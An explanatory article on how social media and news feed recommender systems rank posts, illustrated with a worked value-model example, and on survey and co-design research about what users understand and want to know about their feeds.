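# Algorithmic transparency in feeds: what users want to understand about recommendation systems, and why they value understanding as control

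## How does a feed decide what to show, and what is there to understand about it?

A feed is the ordered stream of posts, videos or articles that a platform shows a user, and the software that selects and orders them is a recommender system. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X (formerly Twitter), Google News and Netflix all use one. Algorithmic transparency, in social media and news, means that a platform makes information available about how its recommender system selects and orders what each user sees. The algorithms are proprietary, and most users cannot inspect them.

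People who call for transparency usually also hope that users who understand their feed will be able to do something about it. That hope is hard to judge without some idea of how a feed works.

The order of posts alone affects what people choose to read. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten posts from the site's trending feed and asked them to pick one to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts through the ten positions, which changed each post's rank but kept it next to its usual neighbours. A post in the lower half had roughly 40% lower odds of being picked than the same post at the top. Afterwards, 94% of participants named a post's content as a reason for their choices, and only 4.6% named its position. Position made no measurable difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made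 people thought a post was. The screenshots were static and came from a trending page, not anyone's own feed, so the 40% may not carry over to TikTok.

### From millions of posts to one screen

Outsiders have reconstructed the outline of how the big systems work from company blog posts, papers by platform engineers, journalism and leaks. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) draws on all of these to describe a pipeline with four stages.

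The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's own policies, such as nudity or public-health misinformation. A filter can also flag an item instead of removing it, so that a later stage ranks it lower. Moderation typically runs once and removes the same items for everyone, while the rest of the pipeline runs separately for each user.

The next stage, candidate generation, cuts the whole pool to about 500 items that might interest this user. On platforms where people follow accounts, the candidates may be whatever those accounts have posted since the user last logged in, plus some high-ranking items the user has not yet seen. Where following matters less, engineers often use a smaller version of the ranking model that needs less computation, sometimes one they have trained to reproduce its results. This stage has to use little computation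 per item because the pool can contain billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025). Most of the items a user never sees are removed here, before the ranking model scores them.

Ranking scores each remaining candidate and sorts the list by score. This is the stage with a formula, and the one people usually mean by "the algorithm".

Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, because sorting by individual scores can fill the top of the screen with posts about the same controversy. Instagram's Explore page has applied a penalty to successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many similar videos can appear within a sequence of a given length. The platform may also insert ads, which a different recommender chooses. The final set of items shown to the user is called the slate.

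The four stages describe most feeds fairly well, but real systems are messier. X, for instance, filters posts both before scoring them and after selecting the top ones. Some newer systems merge stages. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, replaced its pipeline with a single generative model, OneRec, which costs 10.6% as much to run, according to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025). *GenPage* (2026) describes a Netflix test comparing its existing multi-stage system with a model that builds the entire homepage at once. Baidu has run a combined retrieval and ranking system in its main app since February 2026. But the paper on Baidu's system, *UNIQUE* (2026), also describes the staged pipeline as widely adopted across the industry, and according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), generative models most often handle candidate generation inside an otherwise conventional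 pipeline.

### The value model

To rank, a platform needs to turn "would this be good to show?" into a number. It does so with a value model, a formula that combines several predictions about an item into one score. For each user and each post, models that engineers have trained on past behaviour estimate the probability that the user will like the post, comment on it or share it, and how long the user will look at it (dwell time). The formula multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article about recommenders and authenticity, writes out the simplified version that Thorburn and colleagues gave:

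Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The terms with a minus sign estimate what kind of thing the item is, rather than what the user will do, and they let a platform push down material that would otherwise rank highly. Thorburn and colleagues say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone.

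Suppose two posts, A and B, are candidates for the top of one user's feed. Both have the same expected dwell time, so it doesn't affect which ranks higher, and neither appears to come from a fake account or contain low-quality news. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
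| Comment | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Score | | | **0.55** | | **0.70** |

The user is three times as likely to like A, but B still ranks first because a one-in-twenty chance of a share adds half a point to its score. If the share weight drops from 10 to 4, A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.40, so A ranks first, even though the posts and the user are the same. The ranking flips at a share weight of 6.25, so whoever set the weight at the platform determined the order.

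The comparison depends heavily on assuming equal dwell time. The simplified formula does not specify a unit for dwell time. If the unit were seconds, one extra second of expected viewing would add four points and outweigh everything else in the table.

Platforms set their weights in different ways. YouTube has favoured watch time, while TikTok has favoured retention and time in the app. Facebook has personalised the weights for each user, and Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to choose weights that raise one overriding measure, such as retention. Weights also need updating, because a change in design can change what a signal means. If designers make the like button bigger, people press it more, and a like becomes weaker evidence that they valued the post.

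X's system has the same structure. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a reading of the company's code that gives a like 0.5 points, a repost about 1, a follow about 4, a reply about 5, and a share by copying the post's link about 20. With these weights, ignoring clickbait and counting every share as a repost, B scores 0.60 and A scores 0.41. If the shares are copied links instead, B scores 1.55 and A scores 0.60. The two ways of sharing a post therefore differ about twentyfold in value, and a user who picks one over the other is unlikely to know this.

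### What a user could know about A and B

When a user sees this feed with B at the top, several different pieces of knowledge could count as understanding the feed, and the user can have one without the others.

The most basic thing to understand is that ranking happens at all. Researchers call this knowledge algorithm awareness. A user without it may assume from B's position that B is the latest post, or conclude that the friend who wrote A has stopped posting.

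Brown lists the inputs as demographic attributes, the network of people a user follows or befriends, and, most heavily, behavioural history. Much of that history consists of acts that hardly feel like choices. In Brown's example, someone watches a video for twelve seconds. They may have enjoyed it, hated it but been unable to look away, or stopped scrolling because their spouse had started talking to them. The recorded signal is the same in each case.

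The platform uses those signals to make inferences about a user, such as their interests or political leaning. The reasoning is roughly that people similar to this user engaged with posts similar to this one. The similarity need not match any category a person would recognise, and might be something like having recently bought a novelty sweater. In 2018, Black Netflix users reported that their recommendations seemed tailored to their race. According to Brown, nobody had set out to do this, and the pattern emerged because it predicted viewing.

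Users can easily guess wrong about what a feed has inferred about them. Brown imagines Farah, a Muslim woman who thinks of herself as progressive and whose feed fills with content for conservative Muslim women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to see less of her family. But the system might be responding to her location, since she lives in Whitechapel, a London neighbourhood with a large Muslim population. Farah knows that her feed is ranked and roughly what data it uses, but she acts on a mistaken belief about what the system inferred from that data.

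The weight column of the table shows what the formula rewards. The weights are the easiest part to publish, and they are the same for everybody on a platform that does not personalise them. But a user who knows only that shares count for 10 and likes for 1 still cannot tell whether A or B will come first in their own feed, because the order also depends on the probabilities.

Users would probably benefit most from knowing what a given action will change. A user who wants fewer posts like B could stop sharing them, and if their estimated chance of sharing B fell from 0.05 to 0.03, B's score would drop to 0.50, below A's. Nobody outside the company can tell them how many shares they would have to withhold for that to happen. Under this formula, leaving an irritated comment on B may well bring them more posts like it. According to the description that X (2026) published with its code, muting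 a keyword or blocking an author removes matching posts before scoring, whereas "Not interested" is another action whose probability the model predicts, alongside likes and replies. To a user, these are all ways to refuse a post, but "Not interested" gives the model evidence for its predictions instead of setting a rule.

### Why a single post may have no full explanation

Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, an article about machine-learning classifiers such as spam filters. First, companies keep their methods secret from competitors and from people who would game them. Second, reading code is a specialist skill, so most people would learn little even if a company showed them everything. Third, machine learning at useful scale fits huge numbers of parameters to huge amounts of data, in a way that does not match how people give reasons.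 This third kind of opacity also affects the engineers who built the system.

All three apply to post B. Publishing the share weight of 10 would remove some secrecy, and a clear paragraph about weighted sums would make up for the missing skill. Neither would explain why the predicted chance of a share was 0.05. X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and that a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, works out relevance from the user's engagement history. Such a system has no line reading "this user likes angry posts about parking" that someone could look up and show them.

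Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at a media institute in Hamburg, made a related complaint about X in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* in January 2026. He said earlier code openly gave special treatment to posts by the platform's owner, Elon Musk, while any such preferences in the new version are inside the trained model, where people reading the code can't find them. This is still true of the predictions but less true of the weights, which people could read and argue about by August.

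Thorburn and colleagues think recommenders need not be mysterious, since they all run on the same basic principles. This seems right for recommenders in general, because anyone who has followed the sum in the table has the main idea. But a user is likely to ask the narrower question of why a particular post appeared on their screen, and Burrell's third source of opacity makes that harder to answer.

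That question has many true answers. B is on top because the platform counts a share ten times as heavily as a like, and because the model put the chance of a share above 3.5%, where B would tie with A if its other numbers stayed the same. B also got through candidate generation when a million other posts did not, and no other post by the same author appeared just above it and triggered a penalty. A platform could report all of these reasons accurately. But the user most wants to know what about *them* produced the 0.05, and there may be no short, true and complete answer to that.

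A post's score also doesn't determine how many people see it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares platforms to road traffic. Adding a road can slow everyone down because drivers respond to it, and users and creators respond to ranking too. The code Twitter released in 2023 revealed how much extra score a paying subscriber's posts received. But in the Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan showed that the gain in reach could still be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

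### Transparency, understanding and control

Users understand a feed when they can say correctly why items appear and what would change them. A platform can be transparent without its users having this understanding. X has published more of its code than any other large network, but researchers told Engadget that the release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how the platform works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

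Users have actual control when their actions change the feed as they intended, and perceived control when they believe or feel that they can influence it. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) warn in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that the two can differ, since people can be pleased with a setting that does nothing and fail to notice one that does a great deal. They define control as choosing what content one sees, choosing the type and degree of personalisation, and understanding the processes behind it. But if understanding is part of control by definition, we can't use evidence to test whether understanding leads to control, so it is better to keep the two terms separate.

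Suppose the platform in the example added a slider marked "show me fewer viral posts", which lowers the share weight for one user. If the user lowers the weight to 4, A ranks above B, and the user has actual control over that pair whether or not they have heard of a value model. If the designers set the minimum weight at 7, moving the slider all the way down changes the scores to 0.52 for A and 0.55 for B, so B stays at the top of the feed.

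## How well do people understand their feeds, and how much control do they think they have?

Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don’t understand how the site’s news feed works* covers a survey of 4,594 American adults in May and June 2018. Pew asked the 3,413 who used Facebook how well they understood why their news feed included certain posts but not others. Just over half (53%) said they did not understand this well, including 20% who chose "not at all well". Meyer (2018), in *As Facebook Explains Itself to Congress*, reported that 32% answered "somewhat" well and 14% "very" well. Younger users were more likely to say they had a good understanding, with 59% of those aged 18 to 29 saying so, against 38% of those aged 50 and over.

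Of the same people, 14% thought ordinary users had a lot of control over what appeared in the news feed, 57% said a little and 28% said none. Among users aged 50 and over, 37% said none, compared with 20% of younger users. "A little" is arguably the right answer for most feeds, since a user can unfollow an account but can't change how much weight the ranking gives to shares.

People who thought users had more control over their feeds were more likely to have tried to influence their own. Half of those who said users had a lot of control had tried, compared with 40% of those who said a little and 24% of those who said none. People who expect to succeed may be more willing to try, or people who tried and saw a change may have become more optimistic. Age complicates both explanations, because 46% of users under 50 had tried, compared with 19% of those 65 or older.

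People who had tried to influence their feeds mostly used ordinary features of the site. Of these, 81% had followed or unfollowed groups or organisations, 76% had told Facebook they wanted more or less of some kind of content, 70% had liked, shared or commented on certain types of post, and 70% had changed their general privacy settings or ad preferences. These steps affect different parts of the system. Unfollowing a page can stop its posts from being considered for the feed, while a like only affects the predictions used to rank posts. Ad preferences may not change the order of posts, because a separate recommender usually picks the ads. Pew recorded whether people had tried to influence their feeds, not whether the feeds had changed, so its figures are about perceived control.

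### What has moved since 2018

Pew Research Center asked about control again in November 2021. *Mixed views about social media companies using algorithms to find false information* (2022) reports that one in ten American adults said people had a lot of control over what they saw on social media, and a third said people had none. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 14% and 28% from 2018, because the earlier survey asked Facebook users about Facebook, while the later one asked all adults, about three in ten of whom did not use social media, about social media sites in general. In both surveys, very few people believed in a lot of control.

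People who thought users had less control also tended to view the companies' algorithms more negatively. The 2021 survey was mainly about programs that look for false information. Among people who thought users had no control over what they saw, 41% called these programs a bad idea for society, compared with 20% of those who thought users had a lot of control.

Only awareness has clearly grown, at least in Britain. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, repeats its survey questions each year. In its *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), based on 2024 fieldwork with people aged 16 and over, 85% of internet users said they knew that sites and apps use recommendation algorithms to tailor what people see, up from 81% in 2023. The figure was about 90% among those aged 35 to 44 and 78% among over-65s.

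The British public has largely learned that an algorithm tailors what they see online, but their knowledge of the data behind it has not grown over the same years. In 2018, 71% of online adults had heard that companies use cookies to collect information about them, and in 2024 the figure was 68%. Awareness that companies collect information from social media accounts went from 60% to 58%. Only a third knew of all four methods of data collection on Ofcom's list.

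Other recent surveys cover related questions. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, though the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. A chronological feed is the only kind whose order a user can understand completely, but people can prefer it for other reasons. None of these surveys repeats Pew's 2018 question about understanding, so they don't show whether Americans think they understand their feeds any better than they did then.

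Feeds have also become a more important source of news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 54% of people across 48 markets now get news from social media and video networks, putting these networks ahead of both television and news organisations' own sites and apps for the first time. They are the main source of news for 30% of people, up from 22% five years earlier. Young adults rely on them most, and in 2018 they were also the age group most confident that they understood their feeds.

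### Who knows that an algorithm is at work

In their preregistered study *Attitudinal and behavioral correlates of algorithmic awareness*, Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum (2023) surveyed 990 social media users in the United States and 1,117 in Germany. Age, education and how often a person used social media predicted awareness of algorithms in both countries. The Americans were more aware of algorithms than the Germans and more positive about them, which the researchers attributed to the Americans' heavier use of social media.

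Knowledge of algorithms also varies beyond these two countries. ScienceUpFirst's *The algorithmic knowledge gap within and between countries* summarises a four-country comparison in which Americans knew the most about algorithms, followed by people in the UK, Mexico and South Korea.

*Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviews 169 academic works published between 2000 and 2023. In the surveys it covers, men, younger people and people with more education were more aware of algorithms and held fewer misconceptions about them. Heavy use seems to help people learn about algorithms through what they notice, but one study in the review found that frequent users were not reliably more literate about them.

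People who know more about algorithms do not always view them more favorably. The Americans were better informed than the Germans and warmer towards algorithms, yet in Pew's 2021 survey, about half of the people who had heard a lot about misinformation-finding programs called them a bad idea, a larger share than among people who had heard a little. Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum offer a partial explanation. They found that the link between awareness and attitudes depended on whether users wanted to defend their existing views or get an accurate picture. Users who want to defend their views may welcome a filter that removes opposing ones, while those who want accuracy may resent it.

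### What a self-rating is worth

People can rate their own understanding accurately only if they know roughly how much there is to understand, and hardly anyone knows that about a proprietary ranking system. When Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for their FeedVis study (2015), more than half did not know that an algorithm filtered their feed. Someone who believes the site simply shows everything friends post could sincerely tell a pollster "I understand it very well". People can also underrate their understanding. An engineer who knows that nobody can fully explain a predicted share probability of 0.05 might claim to understand the system only "somewhat".

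Ofcom compares people's confidence with their skill by asking how confident they are at an online task and then giving them an example of it to try. It sorts them into four groups, and the worrying one is "confident and not able". In the case of advertising, 82% of online adults felt confident at recognising it. But when Ofcom showed search engine users a Google results page for walking boots and asked why the four links marked "sponsored" were at the top, only 51% said this was solely because the sellers had paid. About a quarter thought the links were the most popular results, and about a quarter thought they were the most relevant. Four in ten search users were confident but wrong, including 52% of those aged 16 to 24.

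| Ofcom's 2024 fieldwork | Aged 16–24 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they knew companies use cookies to collect customer information | 55% | 80% |
| Said they knew smartphone apps collect data on location or interests | 45% | 61% |
| Said they knew all four methods of data collection | 19% | 43% |
| Saw that a celebrity's Instagram post was a paid promotion | 68% | 86% |
| Knew why sponsored links were at the top of a search page | 37% | 59% |
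| Recognised a fake social media profile | 86% | 73% |

The top three rows are self-reports, so the bottom three, which are tests, are stronger evidence. Older people did better on two of the three tests, although over-65s were less likely than the average adult to feel confident. Older people led by 22 points on the sponsored links, while young Americans were 21 points more likely than older ones to say they understood Facebook's feed.

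None of Ofcom's tests involves a ranked feed, and spotting adverts is a different skill from knowing why one post appears above another. The search test is closer, since it covers why a result appears at the top. Chung (2026) reaches the same view about feeds in *Confident kids, cautious elders*, writing that young people's higher ratings of their own understanding of algorithms reflect greater confidence, not greater knowledge.

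Academic researchers have been slow to move beyond self-report in measuring algorithm literacy, which they usually divide into what people know about algorithms, how they feel about them and what they do about them. Of the 169 works that Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed, 102 studied users' own impressions of algorithms and only 15 compared users' beliefs with facts. Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum (2025) reviewed the same field in *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?* and found that researchers define and measure this literacy in very different ways. They attributed this partly to the opacity of the systems.

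Researchers struggle to test how well people understand their feeds because they often don't know the correct answers themselves. Companies keep their ranking systems secret and keep changing them, and each platform works differently. Researchers who write knowledge tests therefore stick to undisputed facts. One validated scale, by Leyla Dogruel and colleagues, covers where algorithms are used, what data they generally process, what they are meant to do and how they affect what people see. Another, by Brahim Zarouali and colleagues, covers awareness of content filtering, automated decisions, the interplay between users and algorithms, and ethical issues. Other researchers look for specific errors, such as the belief that algorithms are unbiased or that everyone's Facebook feed is the same.

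These tests are better evidence than a self-rating, but they fall well short of measuring full understanding. A user could get every item right and still not know whether an angry comment on post B will bring more posts like it. On X, where people can now read the weights, a researcher could at least ask whether a reply counts for more than a like, though the right answer might change the next time the company changed the weights.

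Research on how people manage their feeds has a similar gap, because most studies describe users' tactics without checking whether they work. Gagrčin and colleagues found four broad ways in which people respond to algorithms: shaping the feed to fit their own goals, going along with it even when it annoys them, trying to game it, and reducing contact with it by switching features off or avoiding a platform. Using many tactics is therefore weak evidence that a user actually controls the feed.

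### Folk theories

People who have never read a company's account of its ranking system still have some idea of why posts appear in their feeds. Researchers call these informal beliefs folk theories, and much of the "understanding" that surveys measure probably consists of them.

Gagrčin and colleagues use the educational theorist David Kolb's cycle of learning from experience to describe how people form these beliefs. A person has an experience with the feed, reflects on it, draws a general conclusion and then tests it. The cycle usually starts with a surprise. People scroll with little attention while the feed is going well, and start to wonder about it when a recommendation irritates them or seems meant for someone else. For example, a woman might dislike the post at the top of her feed, remember sharing something similar last week, conclude that sharing brings more of the same, and stop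 sharing such posts.

Her theory is hard to test. If she sees fewer such posts a week later, the theory seems confirmed, but the company may have lowered the weight it gives shares, or the local dispute that produced the posts may have ended. If she sees just as many, the theory may be false, or her older shares may still count. She has no second copy of her feed for comparison, so a mistaken theory can survive a lot of testing. Farah, in Brown's example, had the same problem when she saw less of her family because of what she thought her feed had inferred about her.

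People can learn things about their feeds from each other that they couldn't learn alone. Two friends who compare feeds, for example, may discover that one never saw a post the other did. People who earn money from their posts learn faster, since their income depends on it. They share findings, run experiments and watch their viewing figures. Self-declared experts also sell advice, which researchers call algorithmic lore, but its quality is hard for buyers to judge. Surveys can miss real skill, because many young people adjust to changes in a feed without being able to describe what they have noticed.

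A folk theory may be true. Some TikTok users believe that the app's main feed, the For You page, suppresses posts connected with people's race, body size, disability, class or LGBTQ+ identity. A single user can't confirm or rule this out from one account, and creators who believe it may censor themselves whether or not it is true.

Megan French and Jeff Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, identified four folk theories that people held about the feeds of Facebook and Twitter: the transparent platform, the rational assistant, the unwanted observer and the corporate black box. Each theory affects what a user would think worth trying, and each is roughly right about one part of the system.

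People who hold the transparent platform theory believe the feed passes on what others post without doing much to it, so they see control as choosing whom to follow. This is close to the truth for a chronological feed, and on a ranked feed, whom they follow still affects which posts are considered for ranking. But when they stop seeing a friend's posts, they tend to blame the friend.

In the "rational assistant" theory, a feed works out what the user wants and fetches it. People who hold this theory will try to teach the feed by liking good posts and skipping bad ones, and will probably feel fairly well in control. The theory is right that the system predicts from behaviour, but it leaves out the value model and makes some failures hard to understand. For example, Gagrčin and colleagues cite studies of women who used these platforms to cope with losing a pregnancy, while the algorithms kept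 operating as if the pregnancy were proceeding normally.

For people who see the feed as an unwanted observer, the natural response is to withhold data. This could be why so many of the Facebook users in Pew's survey counted changing their privacy settings or ad preferences as a way of influencing their feed. Others give up on withholding it. Hazeem, a 20-year-old interviewed by Ofcom, thought refusing cookies was pointless: "Well, they're going to get your information anyway."

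In the corporate black box theory, a company runs the feed for its own ends by methods it keeps secret. The theory fairly describes who sets the weights, and it fits a wider concern about these companies. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much power in politics, though that question was not about feeds. The theory also gives users the fewest options, since those who dislike the result can only put up with it or leave. In 2018, 42% of Facebook users had taken a break of several weeks or more from the site, Meyer reported, but Pew's published figures do not connect those breaks with what people believed about the news feed.

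## What do users say they want to know?

When polled, most people say they would like to know more about their feeds. For *Forced Feed* (2026), a report by Cybersmile, a foundation that campaigns on online harm, the polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over in October 2025. Of these, 69% said they would like "more insight into how the algorithm decides what I see". People could agree with that for different reasons. One might want to know how much a share counts for, another what the platform has inferred about them, and a third only how to get rid of an unwanted post. Interviews can separate these wishes more easily than polls can.

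Luria (2022), in *This is Transparency to Me*, tried to find out what users want to know about recommendation systems. The work was for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on technology policy. It was a co-design study, in which users helped to invent and judge designs as well as answering questions. Luria interviewed 30 social media users individually, and 16 returned for a second session.

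The 30 participants were not typical of the public. Luria found them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and 25 of them had a college degree. Twenty leaned left politically and seven leaned right. On average they rated their technical orientation at 5.6 out of 7. A few used social media to market a business, but Luria asked them to answer as consumers, so the study offers little evidence about what creators and advertisers want to know.

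### Sorting the cards

Each participant first opened the platform they used most, described the kinds of content on it and guessed why it was there. Luria wanted to move participants from asking whether platforms should use algorithms at all to considering what platforms should tell people about them.

They then dragged cards along a line on a digital whiteboard, from "least important for me to know about" to "most important for me to know about", talking through their choices. One deck had 14 questions about automated curation, such as who benefits from it, how the company tested it and whether the user can affect it. A second deck listed 12 types of personal data, and a third listed eight types of inference.

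After the cards, participants had five minutes alone to sketch the report they would like their platform to send them. Finally, they read three or four short passages from the privacy policies of companies such as Meta, TikTok and Reddit. Luria had removed anything that identified the company so that people would react to the wording and not the brand.

Luria analysed what participants said, not where they put the cards, so the study has no scores. A topic "ranked high" if they kept saying they wanted to know about it.

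### What people wanted to know

Users cared most about what personal data the platform collects and how it uses that data to choose what they see. Most accepted data collection in exchange for a personalised feed. But for many types of data, they could not see how the data would help the platform do its job, and they wanted the platform to explain why it collects data and to set limits.

Participants were stricter about inferences. One was comfortable with the platform using anything they had volunteered, but wanted to know when it drew a conclusion by itself, and why. This seems reasonable, since users can see so little of the process.

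Participants also wanted to know what they could change, and to be told plainly what they couldn't, so they wouldn't have to infer it. One asked whether users had any say in how the algorithm works or whether it was all up to the company. Another suspected that platforms explain their settings badly on purpose so that fewer people will use them.

They also worried about data moving between companies. One participant did not mind a platform knowing what they did on it, but objected to it tracking them while they were logged out. Another wondered whether their data might end up in a police investigation. A third pointed out that they could decide whether to trust a company with their data, but not whether to trust a buyer they had never heard of.

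These last worries have the weakest connection to the feed. Data that a platform buys may help it predict what a user will do, but selling a user's data does not change the order of posts in that user's feed. Much of what people wanted from "algorithmic transparency" was about privacy.

Luria's materials may have encouraged this, since 20 of the 34 cards named a type of data or inference and every passage came from a privacy policy. But no card mentioned sharing data with other companies, so participants seem to have raised that themselves, perhaps after reading a passage that mentioned third parties.

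Finally, they wanted to know why they saw the items they did. One participant's ideal report would identify which of their clicks had led the platform to show them an item.

### What they did not much want to know

Participants knew that an algorithm might hide posts from them, such as those from people they rarely interacted with, but this did not worry them much. They were more interested in the posts they saw.

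They showed even less interest in the system's goals because they thought they already knew them, but they gave different answers. One said the goal was to get people to engage with the platform, another said it was to make the feed as personal as possible, and others said it was to sell things. These goals would produce different value models. In the example of posts A and B, a company that wanted shares would rank B first, and one that wanted likes would rank A first. A user who is sure the goal is to make money still can't predict which post will rank higher.

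They reacted similarly to the question of who benefits. "I already know that", one participant said, naming the advertisers and the platform. Luria thinks users would see any claim that *they* benefit as insincere, even if it were partly true. So a low ranking may partly reflect how little people expected from a company's answer. Someone might want to know what a platform is really trying to do but have no interest in its official statement.

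Participants also did not want technical detail. Some didn't care about it, and one assumed they "would not know what anything meant". They did not think Burrell's second source of opacity, the specialist skill needed to read code, was a barrier worth removing.

### How they wanted platforms to explain

When Luria asked what a report on recommendation algorithms would look like, participants expected very little. One predicted "gobbledygook industry language". The privacy policies did not change their minds. Luria concluded from their complaints that explanations should be specific, direct and demonstrated.

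Participants asked for specific wording because companies wrote mostly about what they "may" do. One company wrote that it may receive and process information about the user's location, which doesn't tell readers whether it does. A participant said this lack of specifics raised red flags.

Participants wanted platforms to be direct because they noticed when a company was flattering itself. One translated a promise of relevant and interesting content as "Look how lucky you are that we are gathering your data". Some passages mixed descriptions of data collection with advice to be careful what you send to friends, which participants found condescending or saw as an attempt to change the subject. They were fairly relaxed about platforms making money and preferred the ones that said so.

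Luria used "demonstrated" to mean that an explanation should come with an example. People liked a passage saying that someone who searches for mountain bikes may later see an ad for sports equipment.

That example is easy to write because the ad has one obvious cause. Posts in a feed rarely do, so an explanation such as "You are seeing this because you shared a post about parking" would be specific, direct and demonstrated but could still be wrong.

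### Four mock-ups

Before the second session, Luria and another designer turned these wishes into four mock-up reports for an invented user of an invented platform. All 16 returning participants saw them in the same order. The 14 who did not return may have been less interested in the subject, so the second session probably over-represents people with a strong interest in it. Luria told participants that the interviewer had not designed the mock-ups, so that they would feel free to criticise them.

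"Your Quantified Self" showed large numbers and a bubble chart of how the user spent time on the platform, a little like Spotify's yearly summary. People loved the format, which they found quick to read and more honest than a page of text, but were less impressed by the content. One participant did not see the use of a count of their own posts, and another said that seeing the numbers "just makes me feel like they're monitoring me".

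The "Inferences" mock-up let people click on a topic to see what the platform had concluded about the user and what data it had used. Many called it the most useful page so far, even though they disliked the platform having this information. One said it got "kind of spooky" as the guesses became more accurate, but still wanted to know. A short paragraph that presented inferences about the user as a story made people uneasy, and they preferred the same sort of information as plain data.

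The third mock-up, titled "How the Recommendation Algorithm Works", opened with a bulleted explanation of the main ways algorithms decide what people see. Participants tended to skip this and go straight to an interactive feature below it called "Plug and Play", which was meant to let them change some of the data about the user and see what the system would then recommend.

One participant loved being able to experiment with why "some random thing" was in their feed, and said this would also give them the tools to manipulate the feed. Another wanted to use it to bring their feed closer to who they actually were. A couple of people thought it could help users notice an echo chamber, for instance by showing them what a friend with different politics or religion sees. But one said they would probably play with it only once.

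The feature comes close to directly teaching users how the feed ranks posts, because a user could reduce their record of sharing posts and see post B fall below post A.

Luria admits that real recommender systems are often too complex to connect one input to one output, but thinks even an imprecise picture may help. That depends on how imprecise it is. If the tool showed B falling while the real feed kept B on top, the user would learn something false.

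The mock-up "Data Movement On and Off the Platform" showed which data the platform received from other companies and which it sent to them, and suggested that users could drag a type of data to stop the platform sharing it. One participant said "This is transparency to me", which became the title of the report. Another said that it gave "the power 100% back to the user". People wanted detail but saw that deciding about each type of data would be tedious. Some suggested a single button that would set everything at once, with the option to adjust the settings afterwards.

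Participants saw only pictures of settings, which weren't connected to a real feed. Their praise for control, including one participant's feeling that power had returned to the user, is therefore evidence only of perceived control.

### What Instagram users asked for

Short-video users in Britain wanted many of the same things but cared much more about what their feeds left out. In *I Want to Hear Things From the Other Side* (2026), Khan and Webb surveyed 73 people, 52 of whom mainly used Reels, Instagram's short-video feed. They also interviewed ten heavy Reels users.

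| Survey statement, paraphrased | Reels users who agreed (of 52) |
|---|---|
| My likes, comments and shares affect my feed | 51 |
| My viewing history affects my recommendations | 50 |
| I would like to know more about how the platform decides what to show | 48 |
| I would like more control over the types of content it recommends | 45 |
| I would like to see more diverse viewpoints | 44 |
| The content is usually relevant to my interests | 40 |
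| I would like settings for exploring new topics | 39 |
| I sometimes feel manipulated by the recommendations | 34 |
| I only see content that matches my views | 30 |
| Seeing the same type of content repeatedly overwhelms me | 28 |

Almost all of these people already believed that their behaviour shaped their feed, yet almost all wanted to know more. The interviews suggest that they wanted to know what the system had inferred from their behaviour. One person complained that clicking on something just because it stood out brought a stream of similar videos they didn't want. Another had been looking at vegan food and now saw nothing else, though they would have been happy to watch people cook other things.

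One of the interviewees wanted an explanation like the one Facebook attaches to its ads, so that they could see the criteria and then adjust them. Another proposed a "temperature slider" to set how much randomness went into the feed. A third wanted Instagram to tell people when they were in a filter bubble and let them switch off the filtering to see what they would get.

Two interviewees wanted to know about more than their own feeds. One wanted Instagram to publish its algorithm, as X has done, because people would then probably know if there was anything suspicious in it. Someone could want this without planning to read the code. The other wanted to be sure that the platform was not choosing content by skin colour or income, and wanted to see what both rich and very poor people were getting. Checking this requires comparing feeds, so explaining one person's feed would not be enough.

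One interviewee said that if they knew how the recommendations worked, they would feel that the algorithm had less control over them. Another was "torn" because they used Instagram for fun and thought that learning how it had built their profile would make them anxious.

The interest in other viewpoints looks very different from what Luria's participants said about hidden posts. Some of the difference may come from the feeds, since Reels relies much less than older networks on whom a person follows, but more of it may come from the researchers' questions. Khan and Webb set out to study filter bubbles and asked people directly whether they would like more diverse viewpoints. Luria's participants had to rank hidden content against their own personal data, so they may have cared about hidden content and still ranked it lower.

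Khan and Webb then built a mock-up of Reels with three additions: a switch for a more diverse feed, which users could set separately for topics such as politics and food; a page for discovering new topics, with a shuffle button; and a "Why you are seeing this post" option, with a list of the topics shaping the feed. Ten people tried it, including five from the interviews. Its average score on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, was 77 out of 100, which counts as good.

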